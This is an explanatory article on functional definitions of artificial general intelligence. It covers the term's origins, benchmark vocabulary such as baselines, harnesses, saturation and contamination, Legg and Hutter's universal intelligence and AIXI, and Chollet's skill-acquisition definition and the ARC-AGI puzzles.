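# Functional definitions of artificial general intelligence and the tests for meeting them

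## What a functional definition of AGI is and what it has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad problem-solving ability, unlike a system built for a single job such as playing chess or filtering spam. Researchers roughly agree on this, but they disagree about how broad and how strong the ability has to be. A functional definition of AGI classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works inside or whether it has any experience.

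### Function, mechanism and mind

Other definitions of AGI require consciousness, a resemblance to the human brain, or a particular mechanism, such as a certain architecture. A program that did every office job as well as a person, but without consciousness and by methods no brain uses, would be AGI on a functional definition and could fail all the others. A faithful simulation of a brain would resemble the brain, but it would be useless in practice if it took a year to finish a sentence.

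The functional approach goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question "can machines think?" with whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that Turing did this because thinking was hard to define. Functional definitions of AGI likewise avoid claims about the nature of mind in favor of criteria that an outsider can check.

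*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which argues for a definition by internal process, objects that performance-based definitions have no architectural content and so give engineers no idea what to build. That is true, but functional definitions are not meant to guide design. A load limit for bridges does not explain how to build one either, and inspectors still need it. The paper also objects that benchmarks have been used as a proxy for general ability although no one has established that they measure it. This objection is harder to answer, because a functional definition depends on the quality of its test.

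### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence wherever industry or the military would otherwise need it. Examples included managing a mine and planning a battle. The systems did not have to copy the brain's design or be "conscious". Apart from the comparison with the brain's complexity and speed, this is a functional definition, and a demanding one. AI researchers overlooked the paper for eight years, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu.

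The field got the term from a book title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but that would imply calling the chess computer Deep Blue "weak AI", which is an odd name for it. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The editors therefore chose a term that refers to range of ability rather than to minds. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) cites it as 2007. Goertzel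 learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the term only some years after choosing the title.

"General" in that title marked a contrast with narrow AI. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people now use the term for superhuman intelligence or for consciousness. The range of tasks a system can attempt is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow set of tasks, while the first large language models could attempt almost anything but were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes "general" literally and dates AGI to the arrival of those models. Most current definitions require both range and a level of performance, usually a human one, and the level requirement causes most of the difficulty.

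### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. OSWorld 2.0, for example, measures how well a model operates a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in September 2026, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

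Reading such a score as "better than people" requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group on the same tasks, and the result depends heavily on which group is chosen. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small game-like environments that come without instructions. Its scoring compares the number of moves a system makes with the number a person makes. At launch that person was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April the foundation acknowledged in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that this baseline was too sensitive to luck, since in at least one level an unlucky early choice made the shortest path permanently unreachable. By September it was using the median player among those who finished the level, which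 made the baseline easier to match without requiring any change to the puzzles.

The *harness* is the software that gives a model its memory, tools and tasks during a test. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI then ran the same model with two settings that kept the reasoning and summarized older material, and reported 38.3%. François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, accepted such general-purpose settings as fair if testers report them along with the cost. He ruled out harnesses made specially for the benchmark, in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Specially made harnesses can fail on unfamiliar tasks. In an earlier test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on an environment the harness's builders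 knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example. The foundation tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, all six scores fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the benchmark was saturated only in that harness.

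A test can also run out of hard tasks before any model gets a perfect score. METR, an evaluation group, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. But Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The difficulty remained in November, when METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

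*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a system's training data. It is easier to suspect than to prove. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored 30.2% on that test in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. On Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games, the model improved far less over its predecessor, and it did worse than the predecessor when a game combined its rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that none of this shows training on the actual test items, and ARC Prize credited the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning.

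### The choices a definition has to make

Every functional definition answers the same handful of questions, though often without stating the answers.

The most important choice in a functional definition is what to count. It can count tasks done, speed of learning, mental abilities, paid work, or a single telling feat. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions by what they count and warns that shared wording hides the differences. For example, two definitions may both require "human-level" ability, but if one measures output and the other measures how efficiently a system learns, the same system can meet one and fail the other.

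A functional definition also has to specify which people the AI is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a graded scale by Morris and colleagues, uses percentiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe the levels: "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Comparing with skilled adults raises the bar considerably, because most adults cannot program and the median programmer is therefore much better at it than the median adult. At the high end, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records a definition by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar under which AGI must beat "the smartest humans" at all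 human cognitive skills.

A functional definition also has to specify the range of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the DeepMind scale does not require physical work but does include metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for clarification. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the scale for sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of breadth instead. The definition also has to specify whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which gets less attention than it deserves. A system that is far above people on some tasks and below them on others can do well on an average but fail a rule that sets a minimum for every task.

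Autonomy, tools and cost are conditions of the test as well as properties of the system. OpenAI's Charter requires "highly autonomous systems", whereas the DeepMind scale grades autonomy separately. Aguilera Briones finds that neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Chollet states whether it is enough for a system to perform when a person prompts it. Even the cost of human performance depends on how it is measured. ARC Prize paid its players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy used by a player's brain would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity. The two figures differ by a factor of about 19,000, so a definition that requires a system to work "as cheaply as a person" has to specify which measure it uses.

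The required reliability can change a result just as much. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve that predicts success from task length and finding where it crosses 50% or 80%. Huxiu gives a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and only 70 minutes at 80%. It lists these figures under GPT-6, but the label is doubtful because the first figure matches the estimate that Lee reports for Claude Opus 4.6. The size of the drop matters because an employer who can tolerate one failure in five, but not one in two, could rely on the system only for much shorter tasks.

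Finally, a definition has to specify whether it applies to a bare model, a model in a harness, or a group of agents that divide the work. Gubrud's 1997 paper already described "armies" of such machines, networked to work on large problems. A definition that doesn't specify this leaves open whether a group can qualify when none of its members would.

### One loose sentence, several verdicts

According to Aguilera Briones, the phrase "better than the average person at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which people, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The paper then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a similar claim against the main types of definition. That claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

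A definition that counts completed tasks could support the claim if the list of tasks were favorable. The DeepMind scale places the same systems at its first level, "Emerging". They failed Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison across mental abilities, chiefly because of poor long-term memory storage. They also failed under Chollet's approach, because the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. The economic definition gave no answer without evidence that machines were replacing labor. One person chose all the definitions and did all the scoring, so this comparison is only an illustration. Some of the evidence is also out of date, since the best competition entry of 2026 reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

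Newer evidence has not solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked GPT-6 Astra to the creation of AGI at the model's launch on September 3, 2026, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If the cognitive tasks are the games of ARC-AGI-3, the average person is the median player who finished each level, and the model keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, then the sentence is true, because Astra needed fewer moves than that player on 96% of levels. If the model keeps only its own notes between moves, the best overall score falls to 62.7%, well below parity with the median player, and the sentence is false by that measure.

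The result could reverse again with a different human comparison group. The median covers only players who finished a level, so the average person who played did worse than the baseline.

The tasks could also be office work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows, but comparing Astra with ordinary people also requires their score on the same workflows. Finally, the definition could count the experience a system uses, including its training. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet and would have read far less than a person has. Astra and every other large language model fail that standard on their training alone.

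### Five families of definition

The main functional definitions fall into five families, according to what they measure. Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measures expected success across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Chollet's definition measures skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to become good at a new task, given what it already knew. Hendrycks and colleagues, and a separate line of work at Google DeepMind, compare systems with people across the range of human mental abilities. OpenAI's Charter requires systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The fifth family, which goes back to Turing, uses a single decisive test, such as holding a conversation, completing a practical job or making a discovery.

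## Success in every computable environment: Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Universal intelligence covers a wider range of tasks than any other functional definition, because it includes every task that a computer program can describe. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled expert definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically, so that any system, from a fly to a chess program, would get a single score. They call the approach "unabashedly functional". Understanding and consciousness affect the score only if they change how well the system performs.

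### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

In Legg and Hutter's example game, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads two coins will show, sees the result, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, "one head" is right half the time and the other two guesses are each right a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payment rule are the environment. Reward takes the place of instructions, much as it does in dog training, because the definition is meant to cover animals and simple programs, which may not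 understand language.

"As much reward as it can" needs a time scale. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. A discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less, would determine which agent scores higher, but each choice of rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the environment determines how much early success counts. An agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect there.

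The environments also have to be computable, meaning that a program could calculate the probability of each response. They can still involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics falls outside this class.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so a sum over them can't give each one the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favor agents that also prefer simple explanations.

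To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is then a sum over every environment μ in the class:

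Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. A specialist agent earns the full reward in environment A and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.075 |
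| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.01875 |
| Total | | | 0.25 | 0.24375 |

The specialist wins narrowly because its one skill happens to be in the simplest environment. Specialists are usually skilled in more complex ones. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight. A crude learner that only records which action was rewarded after each observation would score higher.

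### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximizes the sum is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described in 2000. If the weights are read as probabilities, the score is the reward an agent should expect in an environment drawn at random, with simple environments more likely, when it isn't told which one was drawn. The best strategy is then to start from those probabilities, update them after every observation, and always choose the action with the highest expected future reward, which is what AIXI does. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes its learning as a process of elimination in which AIXI drops each candidate program as soon as the history contradicts it.

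In the toy case, suppose the first observation is impossible in A and equally likely in B and C. AIXI drops A and rescales the remaining weights, 0.125 for B and 0.03125 for C, to probabilities of 80% and 20%. It then plans mostly for B, but it will still take an action that distinguishes B from C if the information is likely to add more reward later than the action gives up.

No agent has a higher weighted average than AIXI, but AIXI is not the best agent in every environment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, note that a more specialized algorithm may beat it on a particular benchmark. AIXI's top average is not independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

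### The objection that the weights are arbitrary

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In this theory the language is that of a *reference machine*, a universal computer, and program length is measured in bits. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives the example of a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists. On such a machine, environments that involve lists have short programs and therefore large weights.

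A different machine could swap the complexities of A and B in the toy case, so that A takes 3 bits and B takes 2. The specialist's score would then drop to 0.125 even though neither agent has changed, while the generalist's would stay at 0.24375, almost twice as high.

The choice of universal machine matters for universal intelligence, though mathematicians can usually ignore it. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a fixed translation program, so complexity measured on two machines never differs by more than the length of that translator. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters when measuring how far a long file can be compressed, but universal intelligence puts complexity in an exponent, so the same difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100.

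Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable rule of behavior, such as doing nothing, as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so. They construct a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. They call the result a "dogmatic" prior. AIXI can't discover that breaking the rule is safe while it obeys, because the environment it fears looks normal until the rule is broken.

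An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the tester uses another. Any computable behavior, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some machine. Leike and Hutter also describe a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. On that machine every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, so the score depends almost entirely on the agent's first action.

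*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined". Three years later, Hutter and Leike concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

### Replies to the objection

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the machine was simple, and found that natural choices of machine made little difference to the ranking of the basic learners they analyzed. Leike and Hutter's constructions don't contradict this, because they use dogmatic machines, which are designed to prove theorems and aren't natural choices.

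It is hard to say what makes a machine simple or natural without already having a machine by which to judge it. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to require short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. The requirement may not even exclude dogmatic machines. If the dogmatic AIXI's threshold for disobedience is 0.001, Leike and Hutter's bound implies that the dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is also short if the rule of behavior is simple.

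Legg and Veness propose a more practical solution in which agents practice on sample environments before the test. A strong learner can then learn the weights the tester has chosen. Weaker agents' scores would still depend on that choice, and practice might not help a dogmatic AIXI, because it would avoid breaking its rule during practice too.

The tester could also choose a machine that resembles the real world, so that each kind of problem has about the weight it has in life. Legg and Veness consider this the best option for a tester who wants a complex machine, though such machines are hard to build. Somebody would also have to decide which problems the real world contains and how often they occur, which would give up part of the original aim of a measure free of human choices.

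Another criticism would apply even if everyone agreed on a machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the mathematical definition. The criticism has force because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it takes a further argument to show that success in a simple environment should count for more. Legg and Hutter argue that the weights reward agents for following good advice. That works to the extent that the advice is good, which depends on whether the environments that matter tend to be simple in the chosen language.

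The objection defeats the claim that universal intelligence is a single objective quantity. A score can still be useful if the tester states the machine, just as a benchmark score is useful if the tester reports the harness.

### Why nobody can compute the score

To find the Kolmogorov complexity (K) of an environment, one has to find a program that describes it and show that no shorter program does. However long the shorter programs run, some will not have stopped, and no general method can determine which of these eventually will. This is the halting problem, and it makes K incomputable; AIXI is also incomputable.

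Legg and Hutter don't consider this a flaw in a definition, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although a real test can check only a finite list of regularities. If that list were the definition, a sequence with an obvious pattern not on the list would count as random. They argue that it is better to define the ideal and then improve the tests. The same reasoning counts against defining AGI as a high score on a fixed set of benchmarks.

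### Practical approximations

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an "anytime" test. The examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate, which improves with more time. They wanted a test that could assess machines, animals and extraterrestrial life without favoring human abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra with the tests researchers have proposed, describes this one as a series of automatically generated interactive environments for agents of different levels and speeds.

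In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a test of this type to people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. People did no better than Q-learning. According to Legg and Veness, the environments in this line of work had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and rewards and punishments moved along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a file-compression program.

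Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. That is plausible, but it makes such a test harder to use for AGI. A test that removes every human advantage may rate an adult no higher than a very basic program, in which case reaching the human score means little. Legg and Hutter anticipated this in 2007, writing that the human brain is quite specialized for processing input from the human senses and that people's universal intelligence might not be high compared with that of some learning algorithms.

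Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random events. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so the sampling gives short programs more weight without anyone having to calculate K. This saves a lot of computation. The C-test, an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, had to run more than 2 trillion programs to establish the complexity of one program of 15 symbols.

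The agent then interacts with each sampled program for a fixed number of rounds, and its AIQ is its average reward. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, to get around the halting problem. They also ran every program twice, the second time with rewards and punishments reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked as the researchers expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning, and finally MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter runs because its more complex model of the environment took longer to learn. More planning raised its score. The results were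 qualitatively the same when they changed the number of symbols available to the programs or swapped the order of observation and reward.

This is some evidence that the choice of machine matters less in practice than the theorems might suggest. Legg and Veness acknowledge that the evidence is limited, because BF was the only reference machine they tried and they varied it only slightly. All the agents were also simple reinforcement learners, and the researchers judged whether the ranking was sensible by what they already believed about those agents. Once the environment programs reached about 30 symbols, Legg and Veness found many of them incomprehensible.

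### Definitions that require limited resources

Universal intelligence places no limit on how much computation an agent may use, but Pei Wang put such a limit into his definition. In a 1995 formulation that Legg and Hutter quote, intelligence is the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang means that the system has finite processing power, has to respond in real time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence but doesn't meet Wang's definition, because it needs unlimited computation to choose even one action.

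Legg and Hutter reply that a resource limit is either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they were no longer short of resources. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency, the amount of intelligence a system gets from each unit of computation, as a separate quality.

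Legg and Hutter's disagreement with Wang is clearest in the case of a gigantic look-up table. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by finding each reply in a precomputed list. Legg and Hutter accept that a similar table could have high universal intelligence, since it would succeed in a huge range of environments and they don't consider how it does so. The table doesn't meet Wang's definition, because building it required enough knowledge to fill it in and enough storage to hold it.

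Legg and Hutter are right that a system's achievements don't shrink when it uses more computation. But Wang's requirement captures something that matters for AGI, which is what a system does when nobody could have prepared the answers. Universal intelligence partly captures this too, because it counts reward from the first round onward, so an agent that learns from little data scores higher than one that needs a lot. It ignores only how much computation the agent uses.

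In 2025, Michael Timothy Bennett also defined intelligence in terms of adaptation, and described AGI as an "artificial scientist". Scientists work on unanswered questions and have to choose which experiments are worth the time and money, a skill that a system able to try everything would not need. The comparison also sets a high standard, since most people are not scientists.

Neither Wang's sentence nor Bennett's phrase includes a scoring rule. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system learns, how much it retains, how well it transfers knowledge to new tasks, and how much time, energy and prior knowledge it needs to reach a given level. For example, a tester could measure the training time needed to score 0.9 on a task. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency belongs to the same tradition, although it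 counts experience and prior knowledge rather than computation.

### How Legg and Hutter use the measure in 2026

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues treat the Legg-Hutter score as a continuous scale on which AGI is one region, artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a much higher one, and AIXI is the end point. They call their use of the score "not literal" and don't calculate it for any system. They use it to support their claim that intelligence comes in degrees and that nothing in the theory limits it to the human level.

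They also explain why one can't simply score a model such as GPT-6 Astra. AIXI is a learning algorithm, and universal intelligence adds up the reward that an agent earns over its whole life, including its early mistakes. A trained language model has done most of its learning before the test begins. AIXI should therefore be compared with the model's architecture and training procedure together. To compare AIXI with the trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Nearly all current benchmarks test trained models, so even very high scores on them are weak evidence of universal intelligence.

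Genewein and colleagues connect the theory to current practice. AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner, and a large model that learns to predict internet text could be a resource-limited approximation of the predictor. Adding planning and search would then bring the system closer to AIXI. They think this suggests that current methods could make substantial progress, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive and point to weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

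Legg and Hutter accept that some readers will find "all computable tasks" too broad. They could count only tasks of current or future human interest, but a strict cut-off would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they suggest giving those tasks more weight instead. They also concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to "Competent" on the DeepMind scale. They don't set a threshold for AGI on the Legg-Hutter scale.

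## Learning new skills as efficiently as people: Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that the skills it already has are weak evidence of intelligence. His definition penalizes a machine for stored answers like those in Ned Block's look-up table. The table does well on Legg and Hutter's measure because the score doesn't depend on how the right answers got into the table.

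### Why Chollet does not count skill itself

With enough training data or hand-built knowledge, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task they chose in advance. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, writes that this "masks a system's own generalization power". A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether a system learns well or was given a lot of data or knowledge.

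Suppose two people take the same three-month course in Portuguese and do equally well in the same oral exam. One already spoke Spanish, and the other spoke only English. They reached the same skill with the same practice, but the English speaker learned more during the course. In Chollet's terms, the Spanish speaker had stronger *priors*, which are what a learner knows before starting the task. The lessons are the *experience*. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the exam departs from the lessons. It is low if the examiner uses sentences from the textbook and high if the conversation turns to a topic the course never covered. The *scope* is the range of tasks on which the learner is judged, which matters because someone who learns languages quickly may be slow to learn carpentry.

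Chollet's formula combines these terms. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, a system's efficiency on a task is:

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is its average score over the tasks in the scope. To use invented numbers, if the exam's difficulty is 0.6 and the lessons count for 0.3, the Spanish speaker, with priors of 0.5, scores 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.75. The English speaker, with priors of 0.1, scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5, twice as much. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter define the complexity of environments, so nobody can compute them exactly.

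Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity and is surprised to see it defined by a process. The other doubts that the everyday notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The doubt is reasonable, since an experienced surgeon who has stopped learning still does things that most people would call intelligent. Chollet's definition works better for the "general" in AGI, because a system facing a problem nobody prepared it for can't rely on skills its developers gave it in advance.

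ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An earlier definition on its website required only that a system match "the learning efficiency of humans". The newer definition is stricter because a system fails it if people learn even one skill more efficiently.

### Grid puzzles with a new rule each time

Since nobody can compute the formula, Chollet built a benchmark meant to hold the formula's terms steady. It was originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and its first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle shows at least two pairs of colored grids, typically three, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the output grid. Grids have at most 30 rows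 and 30 columns, and cells come in ten colors.

An invented puzzle shows how this works. In the first pair, the input contains a closed blue ring on the left and a small blue hook on the right. The output is identical except that the inside of the ring is yellow. The rule might be to fill the largest shape, the shape on the left, or the closed shape. The second input has two closed outlines, one on each side, and a long zigzag line that is larger than either. Both outlines turn yellow inside and the zigzag doesn't change, which rules out size and position. The third input has a lopsided closed outline and a square with a one-cell gap in its side. Only the lopsided outline fills, so a regular shape is neither necessary nor sufficient. The solver can conclude that yellow fills any area that blue completely encloses, and apply this to the test grid.

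Solving the puzzle requires understanding inside and outside, but no language or facts about the world. Chollet limited the puzzles to such "Core Knowledge", which also includes the idea of an object and simple arithmetic. Children typically have this knowledge before the age of four. This restriction keeps the useful priors roughly equal for everyone, and the small number of examples limits experience. Every puzzle also has its own rule, so solving one doesn't reveal the rule for the next.

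ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but required more steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles, and at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2.

AI systems took years to catch up. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network trains further on a puzzle's own examples before answering. Making language models larger did little to raise scores, but models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, made rapid progress. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-6.2 had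 reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal, four teams passed the 85% grand-prize threshold on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition, which requires entries to run offline.

These percentages leave out the bottom half of Chollet's formula. CompressARC, a prize-winning system from 2025, has only 76,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It starts from random values on every puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, in about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set, far below 98.5%. But the leading language models had trained on a large part of the internet, while CompressARC had almost no experience beyond the puzzle it was solving. By Chollet's definition, it isn't obvious which system is more intelligent.

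Chollet and colleagues came to believe that some of the models' skill at these puzzles too came from training on similar data, whether or not the labs intended it. They tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of plain numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colors. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the benchmark's color codes. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a lab could go much further by having a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much such training had helped, but they concluded that it is not enough to keep test puzzles private if they closely resemble the public ones.

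### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to find the evidence by acting, whereas a grid puzzle gives the solver all of it at once. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win.

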